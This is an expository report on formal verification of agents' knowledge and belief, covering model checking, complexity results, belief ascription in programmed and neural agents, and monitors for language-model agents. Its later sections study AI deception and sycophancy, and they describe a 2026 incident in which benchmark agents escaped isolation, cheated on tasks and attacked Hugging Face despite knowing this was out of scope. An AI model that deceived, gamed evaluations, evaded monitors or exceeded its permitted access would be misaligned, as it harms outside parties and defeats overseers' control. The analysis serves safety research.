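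### Models too large to write out

Designers usually describe a system by variables and rules rather than writing out its transition graph. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so thirty yes-or-no variables allow about a billion states. This growth is called the state explosion problem. *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) surveys ways of limiting its effects, most of which represent whole sets of states by formulas.

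The seven states of the bridge fit into three bits. Let x be 1 if robot 2 is sound. Let the pair yz be 00 at time 0, 01 at time 1, 10 at time 2, and 11 in a collision. The states in which AG(no collision) fails, f0 and c, are then those with x = 0 and y = z. Robot 1's local state determines y and z but not x. To add all the states that robot 1 cannot tell from f0 or c, the program therefore drops the condition on x, which leaves y = z. So K_1 AG(no collision) holds exactly where y and z differ, at times 1 and 2. The program has found this without looking at any single state. (The bits 111 would mean a collision with a sound robot 2. No run reaches such a state, so the program leaves it out.)

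An ordered binary decision diagram stores such a condition as a graph of tests on single bits. For "x = 0 and y = z", the diagram tests x and stops if x is 1; otherwise it tests y and then z. This takes four test nodes, while a full decision tree for three bits has seven. If the designer added thirty variables that do not affect the condition, the number of possible states would grow a billionfold, but the diagram would stay the same. Once the order of the variables is fixed, each condition has exactly one reduced diagram, so a program can tell at once whether two conditions are equivalent.

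The order of the bits can greatly affect the diagram's size. To represent "robot 1 has the same local state in both of these global states", the diagram compares each bit of one local state with the matching bit of the other. For 20 bits, this takes 60 test nodes if matching bits are next to each other. If all the bits of one state come first, the diagram must distinguish more than a million combinations before it reaches the other state. Lomuscio and Penczek report that programs using suitable representations have checked the dining cryptographers protocol for eight and more participants, with models of about 10^36 states.

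Bounded model checking searches short paths for a counterexample, which avoids exploring most of the model. K_1 AG(no collision) is false if robot 1 considers possible some state from which a collision can happen. For a length k, the program writes a propositional formula that describes two paths of k steps. The first starts in an initial state and passes through a state that robot 1 cannot tell from the present one, and the second leads from that state to a collision. A SAT solver then looks for such paths by searching for values that make the formula true. On the bridge, the solver finds them with k = 1, because f0 is an initial state and c is one step away.

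If the solver finds nothing, the program increases k and tries again. It may have to continue until k reaches the depth of the whole model to prove that no counterexample exists. Bounded checking is therefore better at finding errors than at confirming there are none. Lomuscio and Penczek also describe an unbounded method, which uses a SAT solver to compute all the states in which a formula holds.

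Even small systems have infinitely many states if their clocks are real-valued. Lomuscio and Penczek handle such systems by grouping clock values whose differences don't affect the system's behaviour. In their example, a train signals that it is approaching a crossing, a controller waits exactly 100 milliseconds before telling the gate to close, and the gate then moves within another 100 milliseconds. Bounded checking confirms that the train can consider it possible that the gate will not start to come down within 50 milliseconds of the train's signal. In fact, the controller's delay means the gate can never start to come down that soon.

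### How hard the problem is

If a graph is written out in full, a program can check formulas with AG, EF and K_i on it in polynomial time, because each labelling step only goes through the states and arrows. But checking formulas about single runs, such as GF(position 0), takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the formula, though only linearly with the size of the graph.

Formulas about strategies are even harder to check when agents observe only part of the state. If agents see everything, a program can build a winning strategy backwards from the goal, one step at a time. This fails with partial observation because an agent must choose the same action in every state that looks the same to it. The program therefore has to guess a complete strategy and then test it.

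Most of these results measure difficulty by the size of the graph, but a real tool receives a short description that may stand for an exponentially larger graph. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) determined how hard it is to check strategic formulas on such descriptions. They assume that agents choose actions based only on their current observation, except when agents see everything, a case for which the paper reports an older result.

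| Formulas | Graph written out in full | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| Time and knowledge (AG, EF, K_i) | Polynomial time | At most exponential time, by writing out the graph first |
| Alternating-time logic (⟨⟨A⟩⟩), agents see everything | Linear time | EXP-complete |
| Alternating-time logic, agents see only part | Δ₂P-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| Strategy Logic with knowledge, agents see only part | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

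EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time. Δ₂P contains those it can solve in polynomial time with an oracle for NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. P^NEXP also allows polynomial time, but with a much stronger oracle for problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and a polynomial number of switches between "some choice works" and "every choice works", which corresponds to how Strategy Logic quantifies over strategies.

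The P^NEXP result corrects an earlier claim by Huang, Chen and Su that the problem is NEXP-complete. He and colleagues found errors in both halves of the earlier proof. The proof that the problem is NEXP-hard used a formula about a single step, which can be checked with polynomial memory. The proof that the problem is in NEXP used a procedure that alternates between kinds of choice, which NEXP does not allow.

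They also found that the meaning of "has a strategy" can affect the difficulty of checking more for compact descriptions than for written-out graphs. Checking one-step abilities is PSPACE-complete if the coalition only needs an action that works in the actual state, which player 2 always has in matching pennies. It is P^NEXP-complete if the same strategy must succeed in every state that the members consider possible. Checking that agents can find their strategies, and not merely that they have them, is therefore harder even when the game lasts one move.

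Perfect recall makes checking harder because an agent that remembers all its observations can tell two points apart if its observations differed at any earlier time. The program can't just group global states by their present appearance. It has to track which set of states fits each history, and n states can form up to 2^n − 1 non-empty sets. Perfect recall makes no difference in the bridge example, because each of robot 1's local states has only one possible history. For strategic formulas, perfect recall with partial observation makes the problem undecidable. In the proof that Jamroga and Penczek outline, two cooperating agents with different observations simulate a computer, so a program that could always determine whether they have a winning strategy could also determine whether any given computation ever stops, which is impossible.

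All these results are worst-case results. They explain why no tool is fast on every input, but a particular system may be quick to check if it has a small decision diagram or a short counterexample.

### MCMAS and MCK

MCK and MCMAS are the two main model checkers for time and knowledge that use binary decision diagrams. MCK, the first such tool available, lets a designer choose what an agent's knowledge depends on, such as its present observation or everything it has observed so far. MCMAS reads descriptions in its own language, ISPL. For each agent, the designer lists the local states, actions, protocol, and rules that give the next local state for each combination of all agents' actions. MCMAS also accepts the strategic operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ and the operators for correct behaviour that Lomuscio and Sergot introduced.

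A protocol in ISPL depends only on the agent's local state, and robot 2's local state does not include whether it is sound, so robot 2 cannot have one protocol for when it is sound and another for when it is faulty. The designer can instead give the environment an action "misfire", available only if robot 2 is faulty, which moves robot 2 onto the bridge at time 1 even though robot 2 has chosen to wait.

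Lomuscio and Penczek described both tools as experimental in 2007, and they list no operator for belief based on a plausibility order in either. A designer can often express such beliefs through knowledge. For the trusting robot 1, B_1 φ is equivalent to

(¬K_1 ¬sound_2 ∧ K_1(sound_2 → φ)) ∨ (K_1 ¬sound_2 ∧ K_1 φ)

While robot 1 considers it possible that robot 2 is sound, it believes whatever holds in all the sound states it cannot rule out. Once it knows that robot 2 is faulty, its beliefs are the same as its knowledge. A ranking with more levels needs one such case for each level.

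MCMAS has since gained an extension for Strategy Logic with knowledge, MCMAS-SLK. He and colleagues (2026) treat both as practical tools and note that descriptions written for MCMAS or MCK convert naturally into the compact form they study. Their bounds therefore apply to what users of these tools write.

### Proofs for physical controllers

An aircraft's altitude can take any real value, and so can the pilot's belief about it. *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) handles systems with such quantities by proof instead of searching through states. Its logic, d4L, describes motion with differential equations and has two variables for each quantity, such as alt for the plane's actual altitude and alt_a for the altitude as pilot a perceives it. A learning operator changes what the pilot believes without changing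 the plane's physical state.

In their worked example, a plane repeats three steps:

1. The pilot reads an altimeter, which may show too high a value, but by less than ε.
2. The pilot descends if they believe that alt_a − T − ε > 0, where T is the longest time until the next decision. If they consider it possible that this is false, they climb.
3. The plane flies for less than T seconds, climbing or descending by a thousand feet per second.

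Martins and colleagues prove that a plane that starts above the ground stays above it, however often it repeats these steps. Climbing is always safe. When the pilot descends, they believe that alt_a > T + ε and, from the altimeter, that alt > alt_a − ε, so they also believe that alt > T. Because this last statement mentions only the actual altitude, believing it is equivalent in d4L to its being true. The plane is therefore higher than T, and it cannot lose that much height before the next decision. For example, if T is one second and ε is 100 feet, the pilot descends only when the altimeter shows more than 1,100 feet, so the plane is above 1,000 feet and loses less than 1,000.

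The logic can represent a pilot who is wrong about the altitude by any amount, but this controller is safe only because the observation step keeps the error below ε. Modelling an altimeter that sticks at its last reading would require a different observation step, and the proof would no longer apply.

d4L can express beliefs only about the present physical state, not about the future or another agent's beliefs, so a designer could not state B_1 G(no collision). They would have to find a condition on present quantities that guarantees a safe future, as alt_a − T − ε > 0 does for the plane, and prove the guarantee separately. A failed proof attempt is also less informative than a failed model check, because it gives no path to a collision and does not show whether the property is false.

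### Four combinations of truth and belief

Model checkers usually report whether a formula holds at all the initial states. That result is the same for K_1 AG(no collision) as for AG(no collision) alone. If AG(no collision) is true at every initial state, it is true at every state the system can reach, so robot 1 knows it. If it is false at some initial state, robot 1 does not know it there. To learn anything about robot 1, the designer has to look at individual states and compare what is true there with what the robot believes.

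The table does this for φ = AG(no collision). A cautious robot 1 believes only what it knows, while a trusting one assumes for as long as it can that robot 2 is sound.

| φ is | Agent believes φ | Example | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | Trusting robot 1 at s0 | None, unless the belief is true by luck | Check what the agent believes in states that look the same |
| true | no | Cautious robot 1 at s0 | Missing information | Add a message if other agents have the information, and a sensor if they do not |
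| false | yes | Trusting robot 1 at f0 | An unjustified assumption or a misleading sensor | Remove the assumption or add an independent sensor |
| false | no | Cautious robot 1 at f0 | The system is unsafe, or the agent acts despite its doubts | Change a protocol |

The trusting robot 1 believes φ at s0, and φ is true there, but it would also believe φ at f0. Its belief is true because robot 2 happens to be sound. A designer can detect such luck by also checking K_1 φ, which is false at s0.

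**True but not believed.** To choose between a message and a sensor, the designer can check distributed knowledge, written D_A φ. It is true if φ holds in every state that no member of group A can rule out, so the members would know φ if they pooled their information. Jamroga and Penczek describe a company that cannot tell whether the market is bad, good for small firms, or an oligopoly. One expert can recognise only an oligopoly and another only a bad market. When the market is good for small firms, neither expert knows this alone, but together they do, so two messages to the company are enough.

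Messages would not help on the bridge, because robot 2 does not know whether it is faulty and groups the seven states into the same blocks as robot 1. So D_{1,2} AG(no collision) is false at s0. The designer has to add a sensor that detects robot 2's fault, which would separate s0 from f0.

The most dangerous case is a property that is **false but believed**, because the agent has no reason to be careful. Martins and colleagues cite three air accidents that killed 574 people after sensor failures gave the pilots false beliefs. They include the Air France crash and the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX.

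The designer can find the assumption responsible by listing the states that the agent's information allows but its belief relation leaves out. In the block {s0, f0}, the trusting robot 1 leaves out f0, so the assumption is that robot 2 is sound. If the designer removes this assumption, robot 1 is no longer mistaken at f0, but at s0 it no longer believes that the crossing is safe, although it is. Robot 1 can be right in both states only if it gets new information, such as from the fault sensor.

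**False and not believed.** Here the designer should first check whether the agent believes φ is false or has no view. At c, robot 1 knows there has been a collision. At f0, a cautious robot 1 only has doubts, but its protocol sends it onto the bridge anyway. Better information alone would not prevent the collision, because the protocol does not depend on that information.

No protocol can implement the obvious repair, which is to let robot 1 enter at time 1 if and only if it knows AG(no collision). If robot 1 stays off the bridge, no run contains a collision, so it knows AG(no collision) and should enter. If it enters, a collision is possible, so it does not know AG(no collision) and should stay off. The designer can avoid this circularity by choosing a condition that does not depend on robot 1's decision, such as "robot 1 knows that robot 2 will be off the bridge at time 1". This condition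 is false at s0 and f0 whatever robot 1 does, so robot 1 waits. The model must then include later times at which robot 1 can cross.

Any of these remedies changes the model, so the designer has to rerun all the checks. A new sensor splits blocks for one agent, but a new protocol can change what every agent knows.

### When beliefs and behaviour come apart

A failed belief property does not always mean that the system misbehaves. In the bit transmission problem, the receiver may have the bit while the channel loses every acknowledgement. The sender then never knows that the receiver has the bit, but the only consequence is that it keeps sending. The failure matters if some agent waits for the missing belief before it acts. For example, a robot that requires certainty before it crosses the bridge may be safe but never cross.

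A satisfied belief property can be worse than a failed one, because the belief may be false. If robot 1 is trusting, B_1 AG(no collision) holds at both initial states, so a designer who checked only this formula would approve a system that can crash. The designer should also check AG(B_1 φ → φ), which says that robot 1 never believes φ when it is false. This formula fails at f0 for the trusting robot. It holds automatically for the cautious robot, since whatever that robot knows is true, but B_1 φ fails for that robot at s0.

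Good behaviour can also depend on false beliefs. Rakow's car with the swapped colours turns exactly when it is safe, because an engineer has matched a wrong rule to a faulty sensor. Checking only the car's behaviour would not reveal the problem until someone repaired the sensor without changing the rule.

### The model, the meaning of belief and ideal reasoners

A verdict covers only the runs in the model. In the bridge example, a designer who forgets run r3 gets the verdict that robot 1 knows the crossing is safe. The verdict also depends on how belief is defined. At f0, robot 1 does not believe that the crossing is safe if belief requires knowledge, but it does if it assumes that robot 2 is sound. Counting states gives a degree of belief of 1/2. A designer who reports a result should therefore state which definition the program used.

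Agents in all these logics are logically omniscient, meaning they believe every consequence of their beliefs, so positive results are weaker than negative ones. If robot 1 does not know φ, its local state is compatible with φ being false, and it needs more information rather than better software. If robot 1 does know φ, its information is enough to settle φ, but it still needs a program that can work this out in time.

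The designer wants an opponent to lack knowledge rather than to have it. Lomuscio and Penczek give a formula for the dining cryptographers which requires that, if someone at the table paid, each of the others comes to know this without knowing who it was. Keeping the payer's identity unknown in this sense protects the payer even from colleagues with unlimited computing power. The requirement that the others know someone paid is only useful because they can easily count the announcements. With encryption, a verdict that an eavesdropper knows a secret can be a false alarm, because a real eavesdropper cannot work out everything that an ideal reasoner would know.

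Designers can depend less on ideal reasoning. The pilot in the d4L example only has to compare a reading with T + ε, and the designer's proof covers the step from this comparison to a safe descent. Belief bases separate the sentences an agent stores from those that follow from them, and an extension of MCMAS makes a similar distinction for knowledge. But a model checker takes the stored sentences from the designer's description too, so the designer has to examine a robot's software to find out which beliefs it contains.

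## Finding out what programmed and learned agents believe

A designer can define what an agent knows without looking inside it, because knowledge depends only on the agent's local state. Even a language model has a local state. Its weights stay the same during a run, so it cannot distinguish two situations if its context window contains the same text in both. To define what an agent believes, the designer must also choose which of the indistinguishable situations the agent takes seriously. In the bridge example, the designer stipulated that a trusting robot 1 takes only r1 seriously. For a real robot, that is a claim about the robot, which is true only if something in its program or behaviour makes it true.

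### Beliefs stored in the program

Some programming languages have this link built in. They follow the BDI model (beliefs, desires, intentions), in which an agent has a belief base, a set of goals, and plans that determine how it acts on its beliefs and goals. The belief base is a data structure in the running program. It plays the same role as the belief bases of de Lima and colleagues, but a checker can read it from the program instead of relying on the designer's description.

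AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is a model checker for programs written in agent languages. It extends Java PathFinder, which uses a modified virtual machine to go through every possible execution of a Java program. The interpreters for these languages are written in Java, so AJPF can execute the agent's code and test a temporal formula against each execution. When the formula contains a belief, AJPF looks it up in the agent's belief base at that step. Checking the code directly avoids the risk that a separate model differs from the program, but it is usually much slower than checking a model.

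Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, apply this approach to search-and-rescue robots, satellites and a car's cruise control. Each system has a decision-making agent and a separate control system for continuous quantities such as speed. To prove G ¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, a designer would have to model the physical world, and the proof would depend on assumptions hidden in that model. Dennis and colleagues propose checking G B_agent ¬bad instead, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. They argue that what matters most is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. The agent often replaces a human operator, and a certifier wants to know whether it would decide as the operator would have with the same information.

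Dennis and colleagues paraphrase the formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but the paraphrase is weaker than the formula. An agent with an empty belief base satisfies the paraphrase, even though it never believes that nothing bad is happening. For agents that can hold beliefs about the future, Dennis and colleagues suggest B_agent G ¬bad as an alternative. Robot 1 needs this kind of belief before it crosses.

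The designer lets the checker feed the agent every possible combination of perceptions in place of a model of the world. Suppose robot 1's sensor reports twice before time 1 whether robot 2 is sound or faulty. After each report, the program adds the matching sentence to the belief base. Robot 1 drives onto the bridge if its base contains "robot 2 is sound" and otherwise waits. The designer wants to check that robot 1 never drives onto the bridge while it believes robot 2 is faulty.

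| First report | Second report | Belief base | Robot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | sound | drives on |
| sound | faulty | sound, faulty | drives on |
| faulty | sound | faulty, sound | drives on |
| faulty | faulty | faulty | waits |

The property fails in the second and third rows because the programmer forgot to make the program delete the old sentence when a new report contradicts it. Once the programmer corrects this, the property holds for all four sequences.

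This result does not show that the crossing is safe, because the property still holds if the sensor misses a fault and robot 1 drives on with a false belief. To reach a conclusion about the world, the designer has to add an explicit assumption, such as "the second report is always correct". Robot 1 then enters only if robot 2 is sound, so there is no collision. Dennis and colleagues treat systems of several agents in the same way, by checking each agent separately and combining the results by proof. Users can then see and dispute the assumptions, but the checker has to explore many combinations of perceptions, including some that would never occur.

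### Beliefs ascribed from behaviour

A neural network has no list of sentences to look up, but a designer can still define its beliefs by what it does. Philosophers use the word "acceptance" for treating a statement as true when deciding how to act, whether or not one is convinced of it. Francis Rhys Ward and others proposed a definition of belief along these lines. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use it to find deceptive agents in small games. An agent believes φ if it meets two conditions:

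1. It acts as though it had observed that φ is true.
2. It would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

In their first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its strength and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this action, but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

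A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness, is attacked and gets 1 point. It gets 2 if it defends, so the signaller defends whatever its type. The target's best response is to attack only a signaller that retreats. When a weak signaller defends, the target therefore holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. Both conditions for belief hold, so the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

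Under this definition, the signaller does not count as believing either "I am strong" or "I am weak". It has seen its own type, but it defends whether it is strong or weak, so it fails the second condition for both beliefs. This affects the definition of deception that Sahbane and colleagues use. The signaller deceives the target about φ if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes φ, and the signaller does not itself believe φ. The last condition is meant to exclude honest mistakes. But a signaller that wrongly observed it was strong, because of a broken sensor, would also defend in either case, so it would satisfy the last condition even though it was only mistaken.

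The same problem arises on the bridge. Robot 1 drives on at time 1 in every run, whether the designer calls it trusting or cautious. Under this definition, neither version has any belief about robot 2, so the difference between them exists only in the designer's model. To have such a belief, robot 1 would have to make a choice that depends on robot 2. The definition also ignores degrees of belief, since the target would hold back whether it gave a probability of 0.51 or 0.99 to the signaller being strong.

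Where the definition applies, a program can check it. Sahbane and colleagues go through every possible setting of a game and test the conditions for deception in each. They use this check as a shield during training. The program starts from a policy known to be safe and adopts a better one only if it passes the check. They compare this with a method that removes the signaller's influence on the target during training. Both methods produce an honest signaller in the first game. In the second game, the signaller helps the target guess a number, but in one case out of ten it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. The signaller learns to report the correct number every time with the shield, but learns nothing when its influence is removed. These games last one step and have few settings, and Sahbane and colleagues point out that checking every setting may be infeasible in larger games.

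To apply the definition to a language model, a tester would have to rerun the model with different observations. The tester can easily change the text in the model's context, but telling the model that φ is false is different from having it observe that φ is false, because it may not believe the statement or may take it as a sign that it is being tested. The tester can also try only a tiny share of the possible contexts, so the result is evidence about those contexts but doesn't prove anything about the rest.

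### Beliefs read from a network's activations

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. To build one, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs the model on each, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart by their activations. If the probe then classifies the activations for "the bridge is clear" as those of a true statement, the researcher infers that the model believes the bridge is clear.

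This inference can go wrong in several ways. The labels in the training data record what is true, not what the model believes. These differ when the model is mistaken, which is when a designer most needs the probe. The classifier may also have learned to recognise something that only correlates with truth in the examples, such as what most people would say. Even if the activations contain information about φ, the model may not use it. To find out, the researcher has to alter the activations and see whether the model acts differently, which is again a test of behaviour.

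A probe's accuracy is also an average over test cases, whereas a model checker covers every state in its model. A probe that is right 99 times out of 100 would misread about 12 agents in a group of 1,200. To probe for a belief such as B_1 G(no collision), the researcher would also need training examples about the future of a whole system, and would have to know which are true.

For some learned agents, it is possible to prove properties of the network itself. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a method for checking temporal formulas on systems of neural agents, including agents with memory, in a partially observable environment. These formulas have no operator for belief. Large language models are much harder to analyse. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, cite a result about a simplified type of transformer, the kind of network these models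 are based on. Deciding whether such a network accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, so it takes exponential memory in the worst case.

### What current tools verify in language-model agents

Because of these difficulties, most tools check the software around the language model and treat the model itself as unpredictable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents that use language models to plan and act. It defines a safety property as a temporal formula about the agent's actions and the states in which it takes them, such as the rule that an agent must log in before it reads any data.

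*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, shows how such a check works. It represents the agent's workflow as a graph of about 120 states, such as "waiting for a human" or "writing to the database", and treats the language model as an oracle that may choose any available step. The designer selects from 23 templates for formulas about memory, tools, requests to other services, and contact with people. One template requires human approval before any high-risk tool call, and another requires that every request eventually gets a response. During a run, a monitor records each obligation and its deadline, and raises an alarm if the deadline passes. A slower program checks the complete record afterwards.

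A check of this record covers only the recorded run, so it cannot rule out a violation in another run. The preprint reports that AgentVerify was 86.67% accurate on 15 test scenarios, compared with 80% for the best alternative. If these are percentages of scenarios, AgentVerify got 13 right and the alternative got 12. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias.

One of the templates forbids deceptive answers to a person's question. The checker can apply it only if each answer has already been labelled as deceptive or not, and labelling an answer correctly requires a way to find out what the agent believed when it answered.

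Other tools differ mainly in when they run the check and what they compute. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes rules that can score a finished run or block a tool call before the agent makes it. *AgentGuard* (2025) observes an agent's inputs and outputs, learns a probabilistic model of its behaviour and uses probabilistic model checking while the agent runs. The resulting probabilities estimate what the agent will do, not its own degrees of belief.

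The evidence that these methods make agents safe is still thin. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in the field the lowest grade for certainty, and each claim rests on only one or two studies. The results so far are mixed:

- **Writing the formulas.** On one benchmark, language models translated requirements into a formal planning language with the right meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases.
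- **Blocking single actions.** In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%.
- **Completing whole tasks.** In a study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. They often found another unsafe route.

Some kinds of false belief can be detected from the workflow alone. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June from shared memory and starts preparing a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, but the first agent still books the flight for 14 June. In this report's terms, it acts on a belief that has become false since the agent formed it.

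The software can catch this without examining the model, because it records what each agent read and when. It can lock the date while the agent works, or check before the booking whether the date has changed. Khan gives machine-checked proofs that the detectors find exactly the errors that their specifications describe. The proofs assume that the same input always gives the same output, but most deployed language models can answer the same input differently. Khan also acknowledges that an agent that had seen the new date might still have made the same booking, so the record does not show what the agent would have done with a true belief.

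*Grounded Continuation*, by He and colleagues, presents a verifier that comes closer to checking beliefs. It records what the participants in a conversation have claimed, what each claim depends on, and whether the claim still stands. A language model classifies each new utterance as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supposing or revising. An ordinary program then updates the record, which includes a plausibility order. A new claim passes if the record contains it and everything it depends on still stands.

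In one test scenario, a team chooses a design for an editing tool based on several assumptions, including that documents will stay short. When one of these assumptions fails, the verifier flags the design decision but leaves an unrelated decision about access control in place. On a benchmark where new facts replace 35% to 40% of the old ones, the verifier raised the accuracy of five language models on simple questions from a range of 0.46–0.95 to a range of 0.94–0.98.

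The verifier's guarantees apply only to the record of what the participants have said. If the language model that sorts the utterances misreads one, the record is wrong and the proofs do not help. A claim can also pass because it rests on an earlier false claim that nobody has challenged. And because participants need not believe what they say, an agent might give a well-supported answer while acting on something else.

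### Sound reasoning from a wrong model

Even if a designer could read an agent's beliefs, comparing them with the agent's own experience might not reveal that they are wrong. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose beliefs fit everything they observe but still lead to harmful behaviour. It adapts Berk-Nash rationalizability, a theory from economics in which an agent can represent only a certain class of models of its environment. The agent adopts the model in this class that best fits the results of its own actions, and chooses the best action according to that model. The class is misspecified if none of its models matches the true environment.

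Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. The agent either agrees with the user's mistake or corrects it. It receives a good rating with probability p_S if it agrees and p_H if it corrects. But the agent treats agreement and honesty as opposites, so it assumes that the two probabilities are θ and 1 − θ. It cannot represent an environment in which users like both responses or neither. If it agrees in a share π of cases, the value of θ that fits best is

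θ* = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

The agent then agrees if θ* is above 0.5 and corrects if it is below.

Suppose p_S is 0.6 and p_H is 0.8, so correcting the user is better. An agent that always agrees arrives at θ* = 0.6. This is right for agreeing, but it makes the agent believe that a correction would get a good rating only 40% of the time. The agent therefore keeps agreeing and never makes the corrections that would show it is wrong. The table gives other cases, with probabilities chosen for illustration.

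| p_S | p_H | If it has always agreed | If it has always corrected | Behaviour in the long run | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | θ* = 0.4, so it switches | θ* = 0.2, so it continues | Corrects | Correct |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | θ* = 0.6, so it continues | θ* = 0.2, so it continues | Either, depending on how it starts | Correct |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | θ* = 0.2, so it switches | θ* = 0.6, so it switches | Can alternate without settling | Correct |
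| 0.8 | 0.4 | θ* = 0.8, so it continues | θ* = 0.6, so it switches | Agrees | Agree |

With a correct model, the agent would be honest whenever p_H is greater than p_S. With this misspecified model, rewarding honesty more than agreement does not guarantee honesty, which is certain only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it.

Such an agent is hard to detect from its experience. Xu and colleagues offer a practical test for misspecification, which checks whether any action has results that no model in the class can fit. The sycophantic agent passes this test because one value of θ perfectly fits the results of agreeing and another perfectly fits the results of correcting. The error appears only when a single value has to fit both. In the second row of the table, an agent that corrects users in more than a quarter of cases will learn to prefer honesty, so making it try both actions can end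 its sycophancy.

In a second model, an agent gets 10 points for being honest, 100 for deceiving successfully and −100 for being caught. It does better by deceiving if it thinks the probability of being caught is below 0.45. Its estimate of this probability is confined to a fixed range. If the whole range is below 0.45, the agent always deceives, because even being caught every time raises its estimate only to the top of the range. If the whole range is above 0.45, it is always honest. If the range includes values on both sides and the true risk is high, an agent that deceives learns to stop. But an honest agent never tests the risk, so nothing in its experience would refute a lower estimate that would lead it to deceive.

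Xu and colleagues tested both models on language models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each language model made 50 choices in a row, with its last 10 choices and their results in its context. In the sycophancy experiment, the language models were reliably honest only when p_H was high and p_S was low. When both were high, the results varied widely from run to run, and when both were low, the language models kept switching. This matches the prediction, but a language model that simply repeated whatever had just worked and switched after a failure would behave in much the same way. The experiment therefore does not establish that the language models held the beliefs the theory attributes to them.

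In the deception experiment, instructions to the models set the range of beliefs:

| Range set by the instructions | Behaviour as the true risk rose from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| At most 0.1 | Deceived almost every time, even when they were almost certain to be caught |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | Deceived less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely above 0.45 |
| At least 0.9 | Almost never deceived, even when there was no risk |

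Xu and colleagues conclude that behaviour is completely decoupled from the real risk, but the middle row contradicts this. The other two rows could also have another explanation. A model that has read that the risk is at most 10% and carries on after being caught repeatedly may be treating the statement as an instruction rather than believing it.

They recommend designing agents that cannot form the beliefs that would justify harmful actions. The mathematics supports this for agents whose range of beliefs is known. In the last row of the table, the agent is honest because it overestimates the risk, so its safety may depend on a false belief. For a trained network, the designer would also have to show that the network cannot form the dangerous beliefs, which would require a reliable way of finding out what it believes.

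### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing many AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, in separate environments meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces much of what happened to a false belief about the evaluation.

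Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents soon found a way to produce the required answers without solving them. But they had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, which led to the attack. Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the investigation under the same title, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

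The investigators inferred the agents' beliefs from about 1,300 records of their reasoning and actions and from more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents' behaviour supports the inference. Some, for example, warned newcomers not to look at improperly obtained answers because they thought that seeing one would lead to disqualification. This meets the first condition in the definition that Sahbane and colleagues use. The second is plausibly met too, since agents that had learned there was no check could have submitted their answers. But the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and some of the records contained false outputs that the agents had inserted as tests.

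Let φ be "the scorer checks how an agent obtained its answer". A designer who wanted the agents to be right about the evaluation could have stated the following property for every agent i:

AG(B_i φ → φ)

The agents violated this property, but satisfying it would not have been enough. According to METR, the agents could have cheated successfully with the answers they already had. If their belief about the scorer had been true, they might have had no reason to attack anyone, but OpenAI could have recorded impossible tasks as solved.

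A property in the spirit of Dennis and colleagues comes closer to what the designer needs:

AG(agent i takes an action → ¬B_i(the action is out of scope))

METR reports that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks. They therefore violated this property too, and correcting their belief about the scorer would not have been enough to make them respect it.

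None of the methods described here could have verified either property before the test. AJPF reads an agent's belief base, and these agents had none. They wrote down their reasoning only during the run, and a network may act on something it has not written down. Testing their behaviour beforehand would have required a setting in which hundreds of agents share what they find. The designers intended the agents to be isolated, so a model based on this intention would have left out the runs that mattered, just as the model of the bridge without r3 leaves out the collision.

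To use a probe, someone would have had to think of φ in advance and collect suitable training examples. Even a correct probe result at the start would not have shown what an agent would believe after reading the paper and days of messages from others.

A workflow check that forbade connections to outside systems might have stopped the attack, but it would not have verified what the agents believed. The check would also have had to cover indirect routes, because the agents communicated through an internal service that they were allowed to use for installing software.
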